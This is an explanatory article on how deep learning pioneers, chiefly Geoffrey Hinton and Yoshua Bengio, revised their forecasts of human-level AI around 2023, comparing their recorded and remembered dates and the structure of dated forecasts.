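# How deep learning pioneers changed their AGI dates in 2023

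## Who these researchers are and what they were trying to date

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed human abilities. In the months around March 2023, several founders of deep learning, the field's dominant method, gave such forecasts publicly, and some said that until recently they had expected this to happen decades later. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple computing units on large numbers of examples, adjusting the strength of the connections between units until the network produces the right outputs. Image recognition, machine translation and the chatbots of the 2020s all rely on deep learning.

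Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. ACM, the society that gives the award, credited their work with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing" (ACM, 2019). Hinton, of the University of Toronto and then also of Google, co-wrote the 1986 paper on backpropagation, the procedure that traces a network's errors back through its layers and corrects the connections. In 2012 two of his students won an image-recognition contest with almost half the error rate of the best existing systems. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, applied neural networks to language, training them to represent words as patterns of numbers. LeCun, of New York University and Facebook (now Meta), invented the convolutional network, a design suited to images.

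Demis Hassabis, who did not share the award, is a former chess prodigy with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014, and its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis described DeepMind's aim as a "moonshot goal" of human-level machine intelligence in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

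Two product releases divide these four men's earlier statements from their later ones. OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023.

### AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, but the exact threshold varies among researchers. Hassabis defines AGI as "human-level cognition", according to The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023), while Bengio and LeCun prefer the terms human-level intelligence or human-level AI. In 2023 Bengio defined his term as AI comparable to or stronger than humans on most cognitive tasks.

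Ford treats AGI and human-level AI as more or less the same thing, which is accurate enough in casual use. But AI that can do "most tasks" could still be far from AI that can do "the full range". Hinton explained why to Ford in 2018. He expected neural networks to become much better than people at some things while remaining a lot worse at others. They might excel at interpreting medical images but still reason badly about them. If he was right, there is no single moment when a machine matches people, and two people watching the same progress can date "human-level" AI years apart.

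Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, though its definitions also vary. Ford's glossary defines it as a machine that exceeds the general intellectual capability of any human being, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* more strictly requires that it vastly exceed any human at any task.

In the strict sense, superintelligence means being better than people at everything cognitive, so it cannot come before AGI. Someone who expects superintelligence within 20 years must therefore also expect AGI within 20 years. A forecast of AGI within 20 years, however, puts no limit on how long superintelligence takes, and people disagree about that gap. Ford thought that an AGI would soon become smarter still, perhaps by designing better versions of itself, and anyone who shares that view may use the two terms almost interchangeably. Journalists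 also swap them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he saw AGI "coming into view", but the title of Barfield's *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (2025) refers to superhuman AI instead.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting tournament held in 2022, gives some idea of how much the definition can matter. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, put a 50% chance on "advanced AI" by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they put only a 13% chance on AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They put a 3.8% chance on AI that would push a year's world output above 115% of its previous peak. The answers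 come from separate rounds of questions, and the wording may not account for the whole difference, but a reader who saw the 50% and the 13% separately could think they came from two groups that strongly disagreed.

### The five parts of a dated forecast

Suppose an invented researcher, Anna Roth, says on 1 June 2020: "Unless governments ration computer chips, I am 80% sure that between 2030 and 2045 an AI system will become able to do any desk job as well as a typical employee." Her forecast has five parts: an event (AI matching a typical employee at any desk job), a range (2030 to 2045), a coverage (80%, the probability she gives that the true date falls inside the range), a condition (no chip rationing) and the date she made it.

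- Without the event, she has said that "AI will arrive". A program that drafts excellent contracts in 2031 then proves her right or wrong, as anyone pleases. Forecasting contests avoid the quarrel with resolution criteria, a test that the parties write down in advance to decide whether and when the thing has happened.
- If she gives only a midpoint, "around 2037", nobody can tell whether 2031 would surprise her.
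- Speakers leave out the coverage most often. A bare "between 2030 and 2045" could mean near certainty, or just the 15 years that she finds likeliest. At 80% she allows a one-in-five chance that the date falls outside, which includes never. Any coverage above 50% also pins down something useful: her median date, the date by which she thinks arrival as likely as not, must lie inside the range, because less than half of the probability remains for earlier dates and less than half for later ones. With no coverage stated, even that much is a guess.
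- The day matters as soon as she counts from the present. "In 10 to 25 years", said in 2020, means 2030 to 2045. A newspaper that reprints the words undated in 2023 pushes her range to 2033 to 2048, though she has not changed her mind at all.
- Then the condition. Governments ration chips in 2028, say, and 2045 passes with no such system. Her forecast as she made it is void. The same forecast without its condition counts as a miss.

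Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. In a question reproduced by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, they asked respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and to give the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of existing. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Each respondent's 50% year is their median date, and they give an 80% probability to arrival between their 10% and 90% years.

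Forecasts made in conversation are seldom complete. When Ford asked Hinton in 2018 about a machine as intelligent as a person, Hinton doubted that AI would ever develop as single general-purpose machines. Ford then asked about a system, or a community of systems, that could pass a two-hour Turing test by holding a wide-ranging conversation as well as a human being. Hinton said there was "a reasonable amount of probability" that this was "somewhere between 10 and 100 years" away. He saw a very small probability of it happening before the end of the next decade, and a big one that something else, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus, would wipe out humanity before the hundred years were up. That last remark makes the forecast conditional on human survival, though he did not phrase it that way. The event and the rough date are clear enough, but "a reasonable amount of probability" could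 mean 60% or 95%.

### Recorded and remembered dates

A recorded date is a forecast found in a source from the time it was made. A remembered date is one the forecaster later says he used to hold, whether or not such a source exists. If a researcher announces in 2023 that he used to think AGI was 40 years off and now thinks it is ten, his new forecast is recorded and his old one is remembered, so the size of the change depends on his memory. He may be right, but he may also have held several views over the years and be reporting the one that makes the best contrast.

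Recorded dates show only what someone was willing to say publicly. Most of Ford's interviewees would not attach their names to a year, and Ford told The Verge that those with shorter time frames were "probably concerned about being held to it". If he was right, the dates made public before 2023 tend to be later than what researchers believed, and some of the apparent shift since then reflects greater candour rather than changed views. Ford offered this explanation of their motives as conjecture.

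The clean way to measure a change of mind is to ask the same people the same question twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers who had answered an earlier questionnaire, and compares the replies of 49 of them with their own from three years before. For Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Hassabis, the nearest thing to a first questionnaire is Ford's book.

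### Ford's survey of 2018

Between February and August 2018, Ford interviewed 23 people, including the four pioneers, and let each of them revise the edited transcript before publication. He also asked everyone for the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of human-level AI (a median date). He didn't specify how to judge whether it had been achieved, and he attached no conditions to the forecast. Eighteen people answered and five declined. Only two let him use their names: Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who gave the earliest date, 2029, and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist, who gave the latest, 2200.

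| Year guessed | Years from 2018 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11 | 1 (Kurzweil) |
| 2036 | 18 | 1 |
| 2038 | 20 | 1 |
| 2040 | 22 | 1 |
| 2068 | 50 | 3 |
| 2080 | 62 | 1 |
| 2088 | 70 | 1 |
| 2098 | 80 | 2 |
| 2118 | 100 | 3 |
| 2168 | 150 | 2 |
| 2188 | 170 | 1 |
| 2200 | 182 | 1 (Brooks) |

Ford reported the mean, 2099, and the press repeated it. He did not give the median, which is 2093, halfway between the ninth guess (2088) and the tenth (2098). The six-year gap is small for forecasts like these, but an extreme answer can shift the mean much more than the median. Brooks wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that he wished he had said 2300, which would have raised the mean to about 2105 and left the median unchanged.

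The guesses fell into two groups, which neither number shows. Four people guessed 2040 or earlier, and the other 14 guessed 2068 or later. The figures are also imprecise, because 13 of the 18 guesses were a whole number of decades after 2018. Most people were evidently thinking "fifty years" or "a hundred years", so the last digit of 2099 is meaningless.

Ford called his average "quite pessimistic" next to other surveys, including those collected by the research group AI Impacts, most of which clustered between 2040 and 2050. The size of the gap depends on whether one compares means or medians, because a few very late answers can pull a mean decades past the median. Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups besides the hundred most-cited scientists, and the combined results posted by PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, show a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081 for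 the 50% date. Ford's group is 53 years later by the median and 18 years later by the mean.

It is harder to say why the group was more pessimistic. Ford suggested to The Verge that people who had worked on AI for decades, through its disappointments, tended to become more pessimistic, and several of his interviewees were in their seventies. Another possible reason is that many of the 23 were agnostics or critics of deep learning who thought progress would need other ideas too. Outsiders can't check either explanation because sixteen of the guesses were anonymous.

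No one can match any of those sixteen guesses to Hinton, Bengio, LeCun or Hassabis, or tell whether any of the four was among the five who declined. LeCun told Ford that AGI might take 50 years or 100 and that he was not sure. The list has three guesses at 50 years and three at 100, but these are round numbers that anyone might have picked, so they don't identify him. Bengio refused to give a date in his interview, saying "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," and ruled out only the next few years. He may still have given Ford a year in confidence, so he can't be counted among the five. When Ford asked Hassabis about the path to AGI and its main hurdles, he replied with milestones instead of years. The big ones for him were abstract concepts and transfer learning, which is the use of knowledge from one domain in another that the system has never seen.

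## Geoffrey Hinton's move to 5 to 20 years

Geoffrey Hinton is usually said to have believed that AI would overtake people in 30 to 50 years, then shortened this to 5 to 20 years in 2023. He did give both ranges, but to different people on different days. The longer range is his recollection of what he used to think, so it can only be checked against what he said before 2023.

### What he said before 2023

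For most of the preceding decade, Hinton would not forecast more than about five years ahead. In November 2014 he took questions from Reddit users. KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* reports that he would be disappointed if in five years no system could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what had happened in it. About the long-term future of machine learning, he said only that it would quite likely be something most researchers then found "utterly ridiculous". He also said that DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine, a network that could invent its own sorting procedure, had led him to believe for the first time that deep learning would manage real reasoning "in the not too distant future".

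*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a 2015 conference at the Royal Society in London where Hinton gave the keynote. Hinton told Bostrom there that he did not expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said, adding that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He was hopeless about politics rather than engineering, since he went on to say that political systems would use AI to terrorize people.

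The New Yorker printed the remark in its issue of 23 November 2015, but Hinton made it earlier that year. It gives an earliest date but no latest date, and it doesn't define the AI he had in mind. Taken literally, it rules out every year before 2070, which is a very confident claim about a technology that far away. It was a passing remark that a journalist happened to hear, so he may not have meant it literally.

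By the following March, Hinton would not name a year. *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather' of deep learning, on AlphaGo (Macleans)* (2016) preserves an excerpt from his interview about AlphaGo with the Canadian magazine Maclean's. In it, he said machines would not reach human-level abilities until they had as many parameters (adjustable connection strengths) as the brain. He estimated that the brain had about 1,000 trillion and the biggest networks of the day had about a billion, a million times fewer. When the interviewer asked for a timeline, Hinton answered "More than five years" and refused to go further because he didn't think anyone could see much beyond that. His prediction about radiologists, from the same year, also looked five years ahead.

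In *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview from about 2016 for the University of Toronto's news service, Robinson quotes Hinton as expecting networks with a trillion parameters within five years, a thousandfold increase. Another thousandfold increase over the next five years would have matched his figure for the brain in about 2026. Hinton did not do this sum in either interview, and his five-year rule would have allowed only the first half of it. He also thought matching the brain's size was necessary, but did not claim it would be enough. Still, 2026 is oddly early next to "no sooner than 2070". His dates from these years seem to reflect a general sense that AGI was far off more than a calculation.

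In *Four Questions For*, an interview from about January 2017, Hinton considered whether he would live to see "true artificial intelligence". He thought "probably not" if that meant autonomous agents with human-level perception, language, reasoning and motor control, but he would not rule it out because he could not see more than about five years ahead. He pointed out that ten years earlier, most people in AI would have been very confident that neural networks could never learn to translate from raw text alone, and that by 2017 this was the best method of machine translation. The footer of one copy of the interview credits Gigaom, a technology news site, as the original publisher.

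Hinton was 69. If he expected to live to 90, he was putting the chance of such agents by the end of 2037 below 50%. That is consistent with expecting them in 2045 or in 2070. The requirement is also demanding because it includes motor control, so a chatbot smarter than every human would not qualify.

In 2018, Hinton told Ford it would take 10 to 100 years for AI to hold a two-hour conversation as well as a human being, a lesser feat than AGI. He singled out reasoning as the slow part, expecting it to be "quite a long time" before big neural networks reasoned as well as people.

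In November 2020, Hinton made a bolder claim for deep learning but still gave no date. Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton* repeats the headline of his interview with MIT Technology Review, "Deep Learning is Going To Be Able To Do Everything". He thought this would take further breakthroughs and much larger networks. He said GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, clearly had to understand a lot to write as it did, though how much was unclear.

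Hinton's last known comment on timing before ChatGPT comes from *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought*, an April 2022 podcast from GV, Google's venture-capital arm. When the hosts asked whether the field was on the cusp of AI, he said, "I always believe we're gonna get there in about five years." One host observed that it is always five years away. Hinton agreed and joked that this time he only had five years himself. When pressed more seriously, he said he was "very wary about predicting beyond about five years". He also said that deep learning had not hit any roadblocks and still worked better as it grew.

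The ranges Hinton later remembered, 20 to 50 years and 30 to 50 years, do not appear in any of these interviews. This is not evidence that he made them up, since he could have privately thought AGI was probably 30 or 40 years away while telling journalists that nobody can see past five.

### March to October 2023

CBS News published Hinton's first revision on 25 March 2023, in an interview with the reporter Brook Silva-Braga. Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but now he thought it might be "20 years or less". Silva-Braga told him that some people thought five years and asked whether that was silly. Hinton said he would not completely rule it out, though a few years earlier he would have said "no way". His 2016 answer to Maclean's, "More than five years", supports that recollection. The 2023 figures are reliable because University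 of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* (2023) quotes the same ones three days later, with only trivial differences in the surrounding wording.

Without a recording date, ChatGPT is a safer guess than GPT-4 for what Hinton had in mind during this interview, though people often treat it as a reaction to GPT-4. ChatGPT had been public for almost four months when CBS published the interview. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only 11 days before publication, and CBS may have recorded the interview before that release. The University of Toronto wrote only that CBS had "recently" spoken to him, in an article that mentions ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

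On 1 May The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the paper that a few people had believed AI could become smarter than people, but that he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". He said he obviously no longer thought that, but he did not give a new estimate.

A Twitter user said Hinton had originally predicted smarter-than-human AI in 30 to 50 years and now expected it much sooner, and asked him how soon. Hinton replied on 3 May 2023: "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people, and that nobody really knows, "which is why we should worry now".

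People who repeat the forecast tend to leave out the second half of that sentence. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, made a similar complaint about coverage of Hinton's fears in general. It argued that commentators discussed how afraid he was and how many experts agreed with him, but neglected how confident he was that the fears would come true.

Hinton told the Guardian that week that he would not rule out AI overtaking people in a year or two, or taking 100 years to do so. He clearly did not mean, then, that it was certain to happen between May 2028 and May 2043. His tweet gave no probability for that range, and it is unknown whether he would have said 55% or 90%.

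Hinton told NPR, the American public radio network, that AI might be only five years away. This is the near end of his range of 5 to 20 years, not a third, shorter forecast. A reporter who asks how soon something could happen will get an earlier date than one who asks when it is likely to happen.

Wired gave the range as a 50% chance between five and 20 years from then, which is more helpful than the tweet but also more ambiguous.

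- It may mean that half of his probability falls inside the window. The other half then falls outside, a little of it before 2028 and most of it, presumably, after 2043 or at never.
- It may mean that his median date falls somewhere inside the window and he can't say where. He would then think arrival by 2043 at least as likely as not, and he might think it nearly certain.

Choosing the median would make Hinton sound alarmed, while choosing the version that puts half the probability inside the range of 5 to 20 years would make him sound agnostic. His refusal to rule out 100 years is compatible with both.

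In October, on the CBS programme 60 Minutes, Hinton said that AI might reason better than people within five years, or by October 2028. This claim covers only one ability, so it is not an AGI date, but it is the one that compares most directly with something he had said before, because he had told Ford that reasoning would take "quite a long time". Both statements were recorded at the time, so the comparison does not depend on his memory.

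In early May 2023, Hinton told an MIT Technology Review audience about a GPT-4 answer that had impressed him. He had told GPT-4 that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow, which he had not expected it to work out. He put its reasoning at an IQ of "like 80 or 90", so he still rated people well ahead. In 2014 he had expected machine reasoning in the not too distant future, but in 2018 he thought it was a long way off, and in 2023 he thought it was perhaps five years away.

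### Where "30–50 to 5–20" comes from

Accounts of Hinton's change usually combine his earlier estimate, quoted in The New York Times on 1 May, with his tweet of 3 May. In the Twitter exchange, the "30–50" came from the user who questioned him, and who left out "or even longer". Hinton replied with the new range of 5 to 20 years and did not correct the premise. Because both numbers appear in the exchange, readers can easily credit Hinton with a before-and-after statement that he did not make there.

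In the CBS interview, Hinton gave different figures, saying he used to expect AGI in 20 to 50 years and now expected it in 20 or less. He had therefore recalled his earlier forecast as two different ranges within 37 days, and the size of the shift depends on which one is used. The old and new ranges in the CBS figures meet at 20 years, so they would fit a shift from 25 years to 18. In the composite, the ranges are ten years apart, so his forecast must have moved by at least a decade.

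Hinton may have remembered loosely, but he was also talking about different events. He spoke to CBS about "general purpose AI" and to The New York Times about AI that gets smarter than people, which is a higher bar on most definitions. Somebody who expected AGI in 20 to 50 years could consistently expect smarter-than-human AI in 30 to 50 years or more. Hinton didn't draw this distinction in either interview, and he may not have had it in mind.

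The recorded dates allow a rough check. The table counts the remembered ranges from 2023.

| Statement | Kind | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Bostrom, 2015 (Khatchadourian) | Recorded | 2070 | None given |
| To Ford, 2018 | Recorded | 2028 | 2118 |
| To CBS, March 2023 | Remembered | 2043 | 2073 |
| To The New York Times, May 2023 | Remembered | 2053 | 2073 or later |

In 2023, the year 2070 was 47 years away, which is inside both ranges Hinton remembered, so his memory roughly fits what he had said at the time. But in 2015 he gave 2070 as the earliest date, whereas it falls near the end of the remembered ranges. Counted from 2018 instead, the 30-to-50-year range runs from 2048 to 2068, and only "or even longer" covers 2070. The range in Ford's book is so wide that almost any later recollection would fit inside it.

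The older statements support the direction of Hinton's move, but not an exact number of years. In 2015, 2017 and 2018 he thought human-level AI was probably far off, and in 2023 he thought it might well be near. His statements to Bostrom and Ford also suggest that he had become more open to early dates before any chatbot, because the earliest date he would entertain fell from 2070 in 2015 to 2028 in 2018. Part of that fall may be because Ford asked him about an easier event, a long conversation.

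### Why he moved

Hinton gave two connected reasons, most fully to MIT Technology Review in May 2023. The first is that digital models can share what they learn. If 10,000 identical copies of a network each read different data, they can average the changes that each copy computes for its connections. Every copy then applies that average and in effect learns from everything the others read. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a physicist has to explain quantum mechanics slowly in words. The second reason is that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. Hinton estimated that large language models had about a trillion connections and a person about a hundred trillion, yet the models knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, so they stored far more knowledge in each connection. He had assumed for decades that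 computer models were poor imitations of the brain and would improve as they came to resemble it, but he now thought that they worked in a different and possibly better way.

Neither idea was new to him. In the interview with Robinson, about seven years before 2023, he had said in passing that the artificial learning rule might be better than the brain's, in which case a machine might need only a trillion connections to exceed the brain. He had also told GV in April 2022 that ordinary digital computers are "immortal", because a network's connection strengths can be moved to new hardware when the old hardware dies. At the time he was more excited by "mortal" computers, cheap analogue devices that would each learn in their own way and lose their knowledge when they broke. A year later, he was frightened of digital computers because their knowledge could be copied. The performance of models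 such as GPT-4 seems to have persuaded him to take seriously possibilities he already knew about.

Hinton's change of view is hard to date. The New York Times placed it in 2022, but Hinton told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that he had changed his mind "over the last few months". Both accounts can be right if the change happened in stages.

Hinton's argument about the learning algorithm considers how much a system knows per connection, but not how much it learns per example. A language model reads vastly more text than any person could, so it should know more facts even if it learns less from each page. Hinton himself had called generalizing well from small amounts of data a problem "we still haven't solved" in *Four Questions For*. His point about sharing answers part of this objection, because a system that pools the experience of 10,000 copies can learn a lot even if it learns inefficiently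 from each example.

Hinton's two reasons explain why someone would move a forecast earlier, and why he might stop assuming that machines had to match the brain's 1,000 trillion connections first. (By 2023 he was using a figure of 100 trillion for the brain, and the models still had a hundredth as many.) But the reasons don't favour 5 to 20 years over 3 to 15 or 10 to 40. The range is a judgment, which Hinton himself made "without much confidence".

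### The date from 2024 to 2026

CBS interviewed Hinton again in April 2025. He reportedly gave a range of 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 years or less. These numbers look like "5 to 20" minus one year, but nearly two years had passed since his May 2023 tweet, and subtracting that time would have given about 3 to 18. The tweet's range runs from 2028 to 2043 and the CBS range from 2029 to 2044, so his forecast moved a year later.

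That shift is too small to mean anything by itself. His remark about 10 years is more informative because it indicates which part of the range he thought more likely. If a "good chance" means better than even, his median date was April 2035 at the latest, in the earlier half of the range. The tweet didn't indicate which part was more likely, so it is unclear whether he had changed his estimate since 2023 or only made it more specific.

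Hinton has also talked often about danger, sometimes using numbers that resemble AGI dates. In a July 2025 interview he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within the next 20 years at 20%, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). That is an estimate of harm, not of the chance of AGI by 2045. He could be almost sure of AGI by then and still think that people will probably keep control of it. In an oral history for the University of Edinburgh he described the existential threat as real "even though it's longer term", but this too refers to the threat and gives no date for AGI. In May 2023 he told a reporter from MIT Technology Review, "Enjoy yourself, because you may not have long left," but this was a parting joke, not a forecast.

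Hinton still doubts that anyone can see far ahead in AI. In a conversation reported by Fortune, he told Senator Bernie Sanders that predicting its future is like driving in fog. The next year or two are clear enough, he said, but about anything 10 years away "we have no idea". In 2016 and 2022 he had put the limit at about five years, so by his own account he can now see less far than before. The remark is in tension with his "good chance" of smarter-than-human AI within 10 years. The two can be reconciled, since a forecaster this uncertain should give a wide range and hold it with little confidence. But the remark is a reason to read his ranges as rough expressions of worry about the near future and not to rely on their endpoints.

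By 2026 Hinton was talking less about AGI dates and more about what kind of AI would be built. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted him on the AI companies' incentives. He said someone with stock options who wanted to get to a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", while someone interested in humanity's future might place many smaller bets in the hope of developing "better beings". He gave no year for their arrival in those remarks, so the April 2025 range is the most recent one to compare with the tweet.

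## Yoshua Bengio's move from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years

Yoshua Bengio had argued for years that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. But about seven weeks after Hinton's tweet, he published the same range as Hinton, 5 to 20 years. Unlike Hinton, he also gave a confidence level, which was 95% in June 2023 and 90% in August.

### What he said before 2023

Bengio is not known to have committed to a year or range for human-level AI before 2023. In 2012 he said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, and added, "But ask me again in 10 years," according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). The remark did not commit him to a date, though it now looks prescient because OpenAI released ChatGPT ten years later.

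In January 2016, Bengio was worried that people expected too much of AI. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016), he complained of people "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made", and said that much of that progress came from many years of small steps. But in the slides for his talk *Creating Human-Level AI* (2017), he listed reasoning among deep learning's recent breakthroughs, alongside speech recognition, translation and Go.

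In 2018, Bengio told Ford that "we are far from human-level AI" and that machines probably lacked basic ingredients, such as an understanding of cause and effect. People who have never been in a car accident can imagine one and work out what they would do, but the networks of the day learned the statistics of their training examples and coped badly with anything very different. Bengio refused to give Ford a date because nobody knew how many obstacles remained. He borrowed LeCun's image of researchers climbing a hill and seeing the next one only as they near the top.

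Bengio made the same argument at greater length on 7 June 2019 to Toshie Takahashi, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo. According to Takahashi's *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, he was confident that people could build machines as intelligent as humans, because the brain is a machine, but he did not think it plausible that anyone could know how many years or decades it would take. When she told him that a DeepMind researcher expected AGI in 20 or 30 years, he asked, "How does he know?" She then mentioned a Nobel-winning physicist who thought AGI was impossible or very far away, and Bengio would not commit to that view either. "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years," he said. The obstacles that researchers were working on might be the last ones, or there might be ten more that they could not yet see.

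In 2019, the only numbers Bengio offered were 10 and 100 years, which he chose to show how little anyone knew. Those numbers give a range of 2029 to 2119, while his 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years gives a range of 2028 to 2043. The early ends are only a year apart, so he already considered human-level AI around the end of the 2020s possible in 2019. In 2023, however, he all but ruled out the decades after 2043.

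Many people first saw the Takahashi interview in May 2023, when The Next Web printed Bengio's remark that he didn't know how many years or decades AGI would take. The remark was almost four years old, but it appeared without its date in a list of predictions that included Hinton's new range, so readers would naturally have taken it as Bengio's opinion after GPT-4. By then he had already spoken publicly, in March, about the dangers of AI.

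### Three statements in seven weeks

Bengio's first known range comes from *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he posted on his website on 24 June 2023. He gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, which he defined as AI that outperforms humans "on a vast array of tasks". He described no statistical calculation, so he presumably meant that he was 95% sure of that range.

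On 25 July, Bengio testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he called a timeframe of "a few years to a couple of decades" plausible for human-level AI, but gave no probability. He said that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates too.

In his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published on 12 August, he wrote that he now saw human-level AI as 5 to 20 years away "with 90% confidence".

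In September, TIME reported that Bengio and Hinton each expected AI that "outperforms humans at all tasks" within the next 5 to 20 years. This is the magazine's paraphrase, and it sets a far higher bar than either of Bengio's own definitions. On 6 December, in his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) to a Senate forum, he wrote that he, Hinton and LeCun placed AGI between a few years and a few decades away. Because that range covers three people's estimates, the change from "a couple of decades" to "a few decades" doesn't show that Bengio's own estimate had lengthened.

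| Statement in 2023 | Event | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's FAQ, 24 June | Superhuman AI: outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks | 5 to 20 years | 95% |
| Bengio's testimony, 25 July | Human-level AI: at least equals humans on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades | Not stated |
| Bengio's essay, 12 August | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | 90% |
| TIME, September | AI that outperforms humans at all tasks (paraphrase) | 5 to 20 years | Not stated |
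| Bengio's forum statement, 6 December | AGI: at least equals humans in most or all knowledge work | A few years to a few decades, for all three laureates | Not stated |

Bengio could have held his June and August estimates at the same time, because the 95% figure in June was for superhuman AI and the 90% figure in August was for human-level AI. In June he gave superhuman AI at most a 5% chance of taking more than 20 years. If superhuman AI cannot arrive before human-level AI, then human-level AI also had at most a 5% chance of taking that long. In August he left a 10% chance, double the June figure, that human-level AI would arrive outside the range of 5 to 20 years. For both estimates to hold, he would have had to give human-level AI at least a 5% chance of arriving within five years.

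Bengio may well have believed that, since he told the Senate that a timeframe of less than five years was particularly worrisome. But I doubt he worked it out, and the simpler explanation is that he was speaking loosely.

 

Bengio's definitions make the two events almost interchangeable because a system that beats people on a "vast array of tasks" may or may not beat them on most tasks. Few people can also distinguish being 90% sure from being 95% sure.

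Either figure is very high for this subject, and the rest of what Bengio wrote sounds less certain. In the FAQ answer that gives the 95% figure, he also said that, with luck, superhuman AI might take "many more decades". Taken literally, his interval leaves less than a 5% chance that it takes more than 20 years or never arrives. He also summarised expert opinion as being that superhuman abilities could come in a few years "but it could also be decades".

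He came closer to a complete forecasting question in a poll that he included in the FAQ. He asked experts to estimate the probability that, within ten years, "we will know how to build a superhuman AI system" at a cost that a midsize company could afford, assuming no relevant change in regulation. His own range did not include that assumption. If governments restricted the most powerful systems, as he was urging, and this delayed superhuman AI past 2043, his forecast would count as a miss even though his policy had worked.

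### The earlier view, as he remembered it

Bengio described his previous estimate in four ways that summer:

- 20 to 100 years, in the FAQ
- "decades or even centuries", in the summary of his Senate testimony, where he was describing other leading scientists' views as well as his own
- between a few decades and a century, in the body of the same testimony
- "decades to centuries", in the August essay

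The far end of his old range is therefore either about 100 years or several hundred. The near end is less of a problem, since 20 years is also "decades", but it affects how far he seems to have moved. In the FAQ's figures, the old and new ranges meet at 20 years, as they do in the figures Hinton gave CBS. If "a few decades" means 30 years, the ranges are ten years apart.

All four versions leave out the ten years he had told Takahashi were possible. In the essay, Bengio recalled thinking human-level AI was decades to centuries away around the time he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI risk, which is roughly when he spoke to Takahashi. He could have meant both statements, since people often say that nobody knows when something will happen and still live as though it were far away. Bengio wrote that he had felt good about his research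 because the dangers seemed to belong to a distant future. In 2023 he may have been describing this working assumption, whereas in 2018 and 2019 he had told interviewers what he thought anyone could justify.

The phrase "from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years" may describe only half of Bengio's change. He moved his expected date earlier, and he also stopped maintaining that it was impossible to give one. His recorded statements document the second change well, because he refused to name a year in 2018 and 2019 and gave a 95% interval in 2023. The only evidence for how many years his estimate moved is his own memory.

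### Why he moved

Bengio's reasoning starts from psychologists' distinction between intuitive thinking (system 1), such as recognising a face, and deliberate reasoning (system 2), such as planning a journey. He believed deep learning had made great progress on intuition but was still far from deliberate reasoning, and he had worked for almost a decade on closing that gap.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and took its incoherent answers as a sign that it was still "way off" in system 2 abilities. Over the next month or two he grew more impressed. He decided that the best systems had largely mastered language and were in effect passing the Turing test, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training or better data. But he had argued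 in his papers that system 2 abilities needed ingredients that neural networks lacked. If more computing power and data could bring some of those abilities, researchers might need fewer new ideas than he had supposed.

He also thought he might have one of those ideas. For more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that could potentially bridge the rest of the gap. He told the Senate that this work led him to believe researchers could be close to a breakthrough on the missing pieces. In the FAQ he suggested that the breakthrough might come from training existing generative models with added machinery for reasoning, so that they could plan, imagine alternatives and contradict themselves less.

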